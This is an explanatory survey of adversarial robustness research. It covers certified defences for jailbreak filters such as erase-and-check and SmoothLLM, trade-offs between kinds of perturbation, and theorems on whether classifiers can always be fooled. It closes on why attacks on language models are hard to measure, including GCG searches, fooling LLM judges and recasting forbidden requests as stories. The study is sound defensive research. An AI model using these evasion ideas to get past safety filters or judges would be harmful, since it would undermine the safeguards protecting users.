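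*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies voting to a classifier that labels prompts safe or harmful. Each vote uses only a random selection of the tokens (words or parts of words) that carry the prompt's meaning, so an edited token can affect only the votes that include it. If each vote uses 5 out of 50 tokens, one edit affects 10% of the votes. At worst all of those votes switch sides, so the edit cannot change the result if the winning label leads by more than 20 percentage points. Three edits can affect about 28% of the votes, so the lead has to exceed 55 points. Using fewer tokens per vote strengthens the guarantee but makes it harder for the classifier to tell what the prompt is about.

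Erase-and-check, a method by Kumar and colleagues that Delattre and Cao explain, protects a filter that screens prompts before they reach a language model. The attacker takes a harmful prompt that the filter would catch and adds up to $d$ tokens to disguise it. The defence erases tokens from the prompt it receives, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt, so the defence blocks every disguised version of a prompt that the filter would catch undisguised.

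If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the method takes little compute. For up to 20 added tokens, the filter runs 21 times. If the attacker can add them anywhere, the defence has to try every possible combination. For a prompt of 100 tokens, three scattered additions require about 167,000 runs, and five require almost 80 million. Each extra run also adds a chance that the filter will block a harmless prompt by mistake.

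SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, has a guarantee of a weaker kind. It changes random characters in $N$ copies of a prompt, runs the language model on each copy and goes with the majority. If each copy independently escapes the jailbreak with probability α, then *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives the probability that the defence succeeds as

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

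With 11 copies and α = 0.8, this is 98.8%. But the calculation of α assumes that the attacker's added text stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. For the two attack methods it examines, success declines gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a small probability that the attack still works, estimated from data on attacks. This is more realistic, but a new jailbreak that better withstands character changes can make the estimate wrong. The guarantee therefore loses the main advantage of a certificate such as Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which no new attack can invalidate.

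Certifying a language model itself, rather than just a filter or a vote around it, is harder still. Language models use attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another, so there is no limit to how fast their output can change. Replacement layers with such a limit exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network behind language models) certified at radii comparable to those of image networks. Delattre and Cao add that it is unclear what counts as a "small" change to a prompt. Retelling a forbidden request as a story may keep its meaning while replacing nearly every word, which is far more edits than any of these certificates can cover.

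## Does a defence against one kind of attack work against others?

A defence against one kind of attack usually gives only partial protection against others. Most defences for image classifiers are designed to resist small changes, as measured by a single norm, but an attacker can also rotate a picture, recolour it or cover part of it with a sticker. Training against several kinds of change helps, but it makes the classifier somewhat less robust to each kind than training against that kind alone. A guarantee for arbitrary inputs exists, but only for classifiers that may refuse to answer.

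### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what limits real attackers face. They distinguish five degrees of freedom:

- The attacker may make only changes that nobody could detect, even next to the original.
- The attacker may make any change that preserves the content. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.
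- The attacker may submit anything that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguised face that has to get past both a camera and a guard.
- The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or working malicious code.
- The attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. Most jailbreak prompts are close to this end of the scale.

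Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case of an attacker who needed a change to be undetectable, although well over fifty papers on defences had studied small perturbations of a given input. Norms also don't measure what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel or rotating it slightly is subtle to a viewer but usually exceeds a small norm budget.

Stop signs are the usual example of a physical attack. Evtimov and colleagues attacked a sign classifier by putting carefully placed patches on a real sign. Gilmer and colleagues object that this takes far more skill than covering the sign with a picture of another, putting a bag over it or knocking it down. No classifier can read a sign that has been knocked down, whatever the light or viewing angle. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, so it may not be worth making a classifier resist tiny changes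 if it then makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

Subtlety does matter when an attack targets people who show a picture to a chatbot and trust its answer, a case that Zhang and colleagues have since studied. In one of their demonstrations, a user asks about a drug that can harm an unborn child, and the model, misled by an altered photograph, replies that it is generally safe to take during pregnancy. The user would have been suspicious of a visibly doctored photograph. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or to get sexual images past their filters, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the task and the model. Even here, the user never sees the original picture, so the altered one only has to look ordinary, not indistinguishable from the original.

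The broadest definition of an adversarial example has no budget at all. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it as

$$f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*),$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{O}$ gives the label that people would choose. Nobody can compute $\mathcal{O}$, so a claim to resist "all possible attacks" is hard to state precisely, let alone test. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as lists of known changes or better measures of visual similarity.

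### Training against two kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. They used the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong feature and many weak ones. Their theorem sets an L∞ budget against a budget in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes:

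$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

In the example with 10,000 weak features, the L∞ budget lets an attacker change every feature by up to 0.06. That is enough to reverse all the weak features, a total change of 600, but not the strong one. The L1 budget limits the total change to 2, which is just enough to reverse the strong feature but would move each weak feature by only 0.0002 if spread over them.

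A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the L∞ attack but is never right under the L1 attack. One that averages the weak features fails under the L∞ attack but loses almost no accuracy under the L1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier on this task can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

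The L∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of an example from class +1, and the L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of an example from class −1. In both cases, the weak features then lean towards −1 and the strong feature is +1 95% of the time. The two attacked examples follow the same distribution, so any answer a classifier gives that is right for one kind is wrong for the other.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for certain data distributions, robustness to L∞ changes, which alter each pixel by at most a small amount, conflicts almost completely with robustness to small rotations and shifts. They caution that these distributions are much simpler than real data, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

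The loss on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. A network trained only against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 scored 71.0% under L∞ attacks, and one trained only against L1 changes scored 66.2% under L1 attacks. If a single network could match both scores, it would score at most 66.2% when the attacker picked the more damaging attack for each image. A network trained on the more damaging attack each time scored 61.1% in that test, about 5 points lower, while the network trained only against L∞ changes scored 16.4%.

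Attackers can also mix the two kinds. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on both L∞ changes and rotations with shifts, was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one kind per image, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, for instance each at half strength. On MNIST, the same mixture lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Training on several kinds of attack therefore doesn't cover every mixture of them, and training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks included.

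Training a network on MNIST against L∞, L1 and L2 changes together worked less well. The network seemed robust to gradient-based attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so brightening them slightly had no effect and the gradient was zero, but an L1 or L2 attacker could push a few pixels past the threshold. Adversarial training can evidently cause gradient masking itself when the attacks used in training rely on gradients.

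### Attacks missing from the training

If no list of attacks is complete, a fairer test of a defence uses attacks that its designer did not train against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces such a test for ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. Its six attacks include warping the image and adding worst-case fog or snow. In the snow attack, the attacker optimises the direction and brightness of the flakes.

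Fog and L1 changes have no common unit of size, so Kang and colleagues scored a model $M$ against each attack $A$ relative to the best result of networks that had trained on that very attack:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here Acc is the model's accuracy at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and ATA is the best accuracy that specialised training achieved at the same strength. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as a specialist. These are some of the results, with budgets in steps of the 0–255 scale:

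| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some robustness carries over to other kinds of attack. L2 training more than tripled the network's score on attacks not used in training. But beyond a moderate budget, harder L∞ training raised the score on L∞ attacks and lowered the average on unseen attacks. Testing only with L∞ attacks would have made the 16-step model look clearly better than the 4-step one. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training doubled the computation but raised the average on unseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

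Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover everything that people can't see by replacing the norm with a measure closer to human vision. They ran both images through a neural network and compared its internal values:

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of internal values, rescaled so that each layer counts fairly. To check the measure, they showed people an original and an altered image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the distance correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference (r = 0.94).

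Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks against attacks limited by this distance. They tested these networks with L∞, L2, JPEG-based, warping and recolouring attacks, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. On ImageNet-100, L∞ training scored 0.5%, L2 training 12.3% and perceptual training 32.5%, although the perceptually trained network had not trained on any of the five. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training scored 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for a network trained directly on the test attacks.

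The method generalises better than earlier defences, which generalised poorly. Its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. Laidlaw and colleagues also developed a stronger attack within their own perceptual budget, which reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.4%. Visible patches and stickers fall outside that budget, so there is no assurance that the method would protect against the stop sign attack.

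### When a classifier ignores too much

Making a classifier robust to larger changes, so that it resists more attacks, creates the opposite error, in which its output stays the same when it should change. Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. A network robust to changes of this size still classifies it as a 3. Formally, the classifier gives the changed image $x^*$ the same label as the original $x$, $f(x^*) = f(x)$, although the correct label is different, $\mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$.

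They tested this on an MNIST network with a certificate, which is a proof that the network classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly and keeps the same answer under any L∞ change of up to 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within this limit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The network agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50 images. The proof is correct and the network's answers are stable, but the limit allows such large changes that a stable answer is often wrong.

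Undefended networks made this error less often. On images that the judges saw as a new digit after changes within a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new digit 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. These percentages are based on few images, because only 21 of the 100 automatically altered digits changed people's answers at that budget.

Smaller budgets reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues report that networks trained with MNIST budgets below 0.1 still did worse on these images than undefended networks. The problem also occurs with photographs. In one ImageNet picture, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier should react to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any L2 budget that allows one also allows the other. Even at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a network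 with perfect robust accuracy would have to keep the original label on attacked images that human testers in a study by Bartoldson and colleagues saw as a different object.

A perfect measure of similarity would solve this problem, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task. If a measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, a program could store one example of each class and label any new image by its nearest example, without error. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that we can't expect to find such a measure in general. Imperfect measures can still help, as perceptual training shows, but both kinds of error remain possible.

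### Refusing to answer

In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the attacker knows the trained classifier and the whole defence, and may replace any number of test inputs with any others, however different from the originals. In return, the classifier may abstain, and the defender sees the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before choosing which to reject.

Both concessions are necessary. If the classifier always had to answer, an attacker could find one input that it misclassifies and submit it repeatedly. The same attack works against a classifier that can abstain but fixes its rejection criteria in advance, if it accepts at least one input that it misclassifies. A classifier that examines the inputs as a batch can detect the repetition.

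Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with a chosen class of possible rules, such as all straight-line boundaries between two groups:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the labelled training examples.
2. Search the class for a rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree.
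4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule exists, and let $h$ label what remains.

To show that this works, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true rule belongs to the class, so it agrees with $h$ on the training examples. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would qualify in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Every round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm keeps most unaltered inputs because they come from the same source as the training examples, which it never rejects.

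With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Errors make up at most a share ε* of the batch, and unaltered inputs that are wrongly rejected also make up at most ε*. For $d = 10$, a million examples of each kind and δ = 1%, ε* is about 2%.

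No such limit applies to rejecting altered inputs. If an attacker alters 30% of the batch, the classifier may reject up to 32% of it, including altered pictures that any person would recognise. A classifier can't avoid this in general, because some inputs are so unlike the training data that nobody could predict their labels from it.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. A linear classifier for images of CIFAR-10 size has a VC dimension of 3,073, and getting ε* down to 5% would take about 66 million labelled images and as many test inputs. Deep networks are far more flexible, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them at realistic amounts of data. Part of this data requirement is unavoidable. Ordinary learning needs roughly $d/\varepsilon$ examples, while Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes of rules any method of their kind needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$, which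 is a hundred times as many for ε = 1%.

They also make other demanding assumptions, namely that training finds the best rule in the class, that the true rule does not change between training and use, and that the labels are free of noise. If even the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can in general guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, so an unavoidable error rate of 1% can lead to a combined rate of about 10%.

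A platform that checks its images once a day can wait for a batch, but a car that has to react to a sign can't. The bound also limits the share of errors but not their consequences. In a batch of a million inputs, an error rate of 2% means 20,000 wrong answers. That could be acceptable for a spam filter, but an attacker who needs to get only one malicious program past a detector could still succeed.

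## Is there a proof that every image classifier can be fooled?

No proof covers real photographs. In 2018 and 2019, several research teams proved that, for certain idealised kinds of data, small changes can fool every classifier, or every classifier that makes any mistakes at all. Whether these theorems apply to photographs depends on where photographs lie among all possible images, which nobody knows exactly.

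### Concentration of measure

The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. If a region contains at least half of the points in such a space, almost all the other points lie close to it.

Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give a simple example in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. Suppose the points on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions are split into two classes, with the northern hemisphere as class A and the southern as class B. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so for a random point each square is $1/n$ on average. With $n = 3{,}072$, a random point is typically only about 0.018 above or below the equator, so a slight push moves almost any point into the other class.

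But that push changes the input's true class, so the classifier is right to change its answer. To show that an attacker can fool a classifier, a theorem must either involve the classifier's mistakes or assume that the change is too small to alter what the input shows.

### The limit for Gaussian data

Suppose that every input is a list of $n$ independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and that a classifier gets a share μ of these inputs wrong. The defender would like as few inputs as possible to lie near a mistake. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, the best arrangement puts all the mistakes on one side of a flat boundary. The limit follows in four steps:

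1. Let the mistakes be all inputs whose first value is below some number $a$. Their share is $\Phi(a)$, where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of $a$, so $a = \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$.
2. An input is within distance ε of a mistake if its first value is below $a + \varepsilon$.
3. The share of such inputs is $\Phi(a + \varepsilon)$.
4. Any other arrangement with the same share of mistakes has at least as many inputs within ε of one.

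So for every classifier,

$$\text{share within } \varepsilon \text{ of a mistake} \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon\big).$$

For μ = 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is −2.33, so half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of a mistake, and 99% lie within 4.65. A typical input with 3,072 values has a length of about 55, so these distances are only 4% and 8% of its length. A random change of length 4.65 would leave the error rate at about 1%, because hardly any of it would point towards the boundary.

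Making the classifier more accurate helps only slowly:

| Error rate | Half of all inputs are within | 99% are within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.05 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

If colour values were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 2.33 would become 0.58, close to the standard L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

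But photographs are very different from independent noise. Suppose the data vary in only 10 of the 3,072 directions. A classifier can then ignore changes in the other directions, and the typical length of an input falls to about 3.2. The distance of 2.33 is almost three quarters of that length, so the change is large. The limit is worrying only if the data vary substantially in a great many directions.

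### Theorems that start from mistakes

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes theorems that rely on a classifier's ordinary mistakes to prove that adversarial examples exist from theorems that apply even to a classifier that makes no such mistakes.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, start from mistakes. Their data are points spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if it gets a small share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most of the order of

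$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10.

They trained an ordinary network on 50 million such points in 500 dimensions and tested it on 20 million new ones without finding an error. An attack that moved points along their own sphere still found misclassified points, on average 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

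A network that squares its inputs did better. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, which suits the task, and after the same training it made no mistakes and had no adversarial examples on the spheres. When trained on only a million points, it had an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$ but still had adversarial examples. The theorem therefore allows a classifier to have no adversarial examples on these data only if it makes no errors on them.

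*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any space with concentration of measure. Expanding the region of mistakes by some distance makes it cover half the space, and expanding it by a similar distance again makes it cover nearly everything, like the two steps of 2.33 above. If inputs are lists of $n$ independent entries, the attacker needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them. For 3,072 random bits, changing about 65 is enough to raise an error rate of 1% to 50%. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether the space of real images has concentration of measure.

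Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, covers every class whose distribution satisfies a condition called Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Gaussian data satisfy it, as do points spread evenly over a sphere. For a classifier with error rate $\text{err}$ on such a class, robust accuracy falls rapidly once the L2 budget passes

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\text{err})},$$

where σ measures how widely the class varies. For an error rate of 1%, this is 3.03σ. A classifier without errors is exempt here too.

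Dohmatob also attacked a network that was 98% accurate on MNIST digits. Its accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and then collapsed, as the theorem predicts. But any network would show this pattern if most images were about equally far from the nearest mistake, so the result is weak evidence that the theorem's condition holds for MNIST. Dohmatob says it would take more extensive experiments to establish this.

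Gilmer and colleagues have more direct evidence that the sphere result does not carry over to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. A classifier with a similar error rate could therefore be much more robust than that network. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes other ways to estimate a dataset's limit by measuring its concentration.

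### Theorems that cover perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered the cube of all possible images, with every colour value between 0 and 1. Their theorem depends on how tightly a class is packed into the cube. Let $U_c$ be the highest density of class $c$ anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier gives label $c$ to at most half of the cube, then the share of inputs from the class that it gets wrong, or that an L2 change of up to ε can move to another label, is at least

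$$1 - U_c\,\Phi\big(-\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

For evenly spread data, $U_c = 1$ and a change of size 1 is enough for 99.4% of inputs, which is small compared with the cube's diagonal of about 55. But if a class uses only half the range of each colour value, its region has a volume of $2^{-3072}$, so $U_c$ is at least $2^{3072}$. With two labels that each cover half the cube, the formula then gives no guarantee for changes smaller than about 26.

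Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more pixels does not in itself make classifiers easier to fool. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a two-by-two block, the image has four times as many values, but the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier and the L2 norm of the image both double, so their ratio stays the same. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to photographs being more varied and less tightly packed than digits. This explanation is plausible, although the experiment compared particular networks, not the best possible ones.

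Fawzi and colleagues assume instead that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns $d$ independent bell-curve numbers into a picture. If changing those numbers by a distance $t$ moves the picture by at most $Lt$, then a change of size $2L$ to the picture can alter any classifier's label on more than 80% of pictures, provided no label covers more than half of them. If pictures are scaled to a typical length of about $\sqrt{d}$, this change is relatively small when $d$ is large and $L$ is small.

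They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using a generator that takes 100 numbers as input. For a quarter of the images, a change of at most a tenth of the image's length as a vector should be enough to fool any classifier. An adversarially trained network failed at a fiftieth of that size. So even if the generator models photographs well, the theorem leaves room for much more robust classifiers.

### Why L∞ is harder to cover

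Most of these results concern L2 changes, but the usual test for CIFAR-10 allows L∞ changes of up to 8/255. Dohmatob states an L∞ version in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. This version can't be right for every classifier. One counterexample is a classifier that errs exactly when the first of 3,072 Gaussian values is below −2.33, which gives it an error rate of 1%. The formula implies that an L∞ budget of 0.11 reduces its accuracy to 1% or less. But the attacker can lower the first value by only 0.11, which raises the error rate to about 1.3%.

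Shafahi and colleagues found that their guarantee for the cube is weak in L∞ and cannot be improved much. For ten equally large classes that fill the cube evenly, it shows only that about 13% of inputs are misclassified or vulnerable to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

### Photographs may occupy tiny regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that at least one class has to lie almost entirely in a region of tiny volume. (They call such data "concentrated", which is a different idea from concentration of measure.)

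An input is safe only if it lies more than ε from the boundary of the region where the classifier assigns its label, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that far from the boundary. If we reduce the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.99, only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume remains. A classifier can therefore be robust only if the data lie in this tiny interior.

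Even if each class occupies a tiny region, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could share the same region. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if the classes also rarely come within 2ε of each other's regions. After dealing with the few overlaps, this classifier gives each region's label to everything within ε of it.

They illustrate this with a sphere on which the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of the north pole, and its density rises without limit towards the pole. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and in high dimensions almost all of it is near the equator. A flat cut between the two classes still classifies about 90% of class 1 and practically all of class 2 correctly after any change of size 0.01.

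Real photographs could well be like this. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the photographs in a class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions, and Yang and colleagues found wide gaps between the classes in CIFAR-10. Neither result proves that photographs nobody has collected yet will meet the condition. Pal and colleagues infer from the robustness of human vision and the partial success of certified defences that natural images may meet it. Their theorem gives no general method for finding the robust classifier, but it does show that the pessimistic theorems don't settle whether every image classifier can be fooled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes concentration of measure as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

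### People as evidence

People seem to recognise objects in photographs just as well after tiny changes. If human vision is robust, then at least one robust classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem covers any way of assigning labels, including a person's. It implies that if photographs came from a very smooth generator with a very large number of inputs, small changes would fool people too. They conclude that if human vision is robust, photographs don't come from such a generator. With 100 inputs there is no contradiction, because the changes the theorem allows are large enough that they could fool people.

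But we know too little about human robustness to support the argument. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so researchers can't attack people the way they attack a network. The changes that fail to fool people were mostly designed to fool networks. So many published defences have failed that researchers would not trust a new one tested only against attacks designed for other systems.

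People do not seem to be immune either. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that some adversarial examples fool people who have limited time to look. Some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined misled human testers too.

The comparison with human vision is also partly circular, because human judgement defines the correct label. If a change makes most people see a frog instead of a dog, we usually say that the picture has changed, not that they are wrong. Human vision is good evidence that a classifier can be far more robust than an undefended network, but not that complete robustness is possible.

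### A classifier that exists but is infeasible to find

Even if a robust classifier exists, finding it could take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) raise this possibility in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues' summary of one of the paper's results, a few training examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier if one exists.

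A set of examples can contain enough information to identify a robust classifier even when finding one would take too much computation. Suppose that 1,000 on-off settings describe every possible classifier, and that at least one of these classifiers is perfectly robust. A candidate that an attacker can fool on more than 1% of inputs has less than a $0.99^m$ chance of withstanding attacks on $m$ random examples. With about 70,000 examples, it is 99% certain that every such candidate will be fooled at least once. But there are $2^{1000}$ candidates, too many to test, so the search is infeasible if the problem has no structure that allows a shortcut.

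The two spheres show that training can fail even when a simple robust rule exists. Checking whether a point's length is above or below 1.15 identifies its sphere, and this rule withstands any L2 change smaller than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier from the distances between points, which are typically about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. It also reports that adversarial training of standard networks on these data becomes extremely difficult in high dimensions. This failure concerns particular networks and training methods, so it doesn't prove that the task is computationally hard, and a hard artificial task wouldn't show that learning to classify photographs robustly is hard.

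Computational hardness could also help the defender, since adversarial examples might exist but be too hard to find, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. Digital signatures rely on this kind of hardness. A forged signature that passes the check exists mathematically, but no known method finds one in a reasonable time. A camera could sign its pictures to guard against later changes to the file, but this would not guard against a sticker on the object it photographs.

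Ordinary classifiers have no comparable protection. Shafahi and colleagues mention flat regions of the classifier's output, which mask the gradients that attackers follow, as one possible reason adversarial examples could be hard to find, but attackers have repeatedly got around such masking. For inputs made of independent parts, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that attacks can find nearby mistakes in polynomial time (the work grows only moderately with the size of the input), so defenders can't rely on the search being too hard in that setting.

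### What holds whatever the data are like

A few limits hold however photographs are distributed. If a classifier labels one picture "cat" and another "dog", and we gradually blend the first into the second, the label has to change somewhere along the way. At that point, an arbitrarily small change to the picture changes the label. But the blended picture may not be recognizable as anything, so the change in label may not be a mistake that matters.

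The inequality behind the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also applies to the whole cube of possible images. If no label covers more than half of the cube, at least 98% of all possible CIFAR-10-sized images lie within an L2 distance of 1 from an image with a different label. Nearly all of those images look like static, and photographs could belong to the remaining 2%. This limit does not apply to a classifier that answers "don't know" on most of the cube, but an attacker can then try to push ordinary pictures into the "don't know" region.

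A third limit concerns pairs of real inputs. If two pictures from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the picture halfway between them, and any classifier must then get at least one of them wrong. According to *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), Bhagoji and colleagues derived a limit on robustness for two classes from optimal transport, a theory of the most efficient way to match one distribution with another. Calculating such a limit for photographs requires knowing their distribution. No two pictures from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are within 2ε of each other when ε is 8/255, according to measurements by Yang and colleagues.

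These limits rule out a classifier that gives stable answers on every conceivable image, but not one that is both accurate and robust to small changes on real photographs. Theorems that rule out the second kind hold only for idealised data.

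## Do defences hold up better in language models and other highly capable systems?

Defences mostly don't hold up better in language models and other highly capable systems. Defences for language models have failed under adaptive attacks much as the early defences for image classifiers did, and a Go program that plays far better than any person loses to opponents that amateurs can beat. Larger models and longer reasoning help in some settings, often by making attacks harder to carry out without stopping them.

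### From colour values to words

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the problems researchers now study in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier adversarial problems, which remain largely unsolved.

One difficulty is that attacks on language models have no standard size limit, which makes defences hard to compare. Researchers working on images limited how much an attacker could change a picture, for example to 8/255 per pixel, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so researchers almost always allow any prompt. This also allows attacks that prove nothing, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker already has.

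Searching for attacks is harder too. PGD works on images because a colour value can move slightly in the direction of the gradient. Text consists of tokens, which can't be changed gradually from "cat" to "dog". The gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of swapping one token for another, so an attacker has to try many swaps. GCG, a well-known attack that does this, runs for 500 rounds and tests 512 candidates in each, which adds up to 256,000 queries to choose 20 tokens. Mądry and colleagues, by comparison, trained their network with seven rounds of PGD per image. There is also no formula for harm that an algorithm could maximise, so automated attacks use a crude substitute.

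As a result, skilled people who experiment by hand have often found better attacks than any algorithm. With image classifiers, algorithms easily outperformed people.

When an attack seems to work, someone still has to decide whether the output is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, but Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. And if a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful outputs. Human judges who aren't experts also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

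A measured success rate can therefore be too high if the judge counts harmless answers as successful attacks, or too low if the testers didn't try hard enough. A defence's effect on usefulness also matters, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. This effect is hard to measure because no single test set captures it in the way that clean accuracy does for a classifier.

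### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

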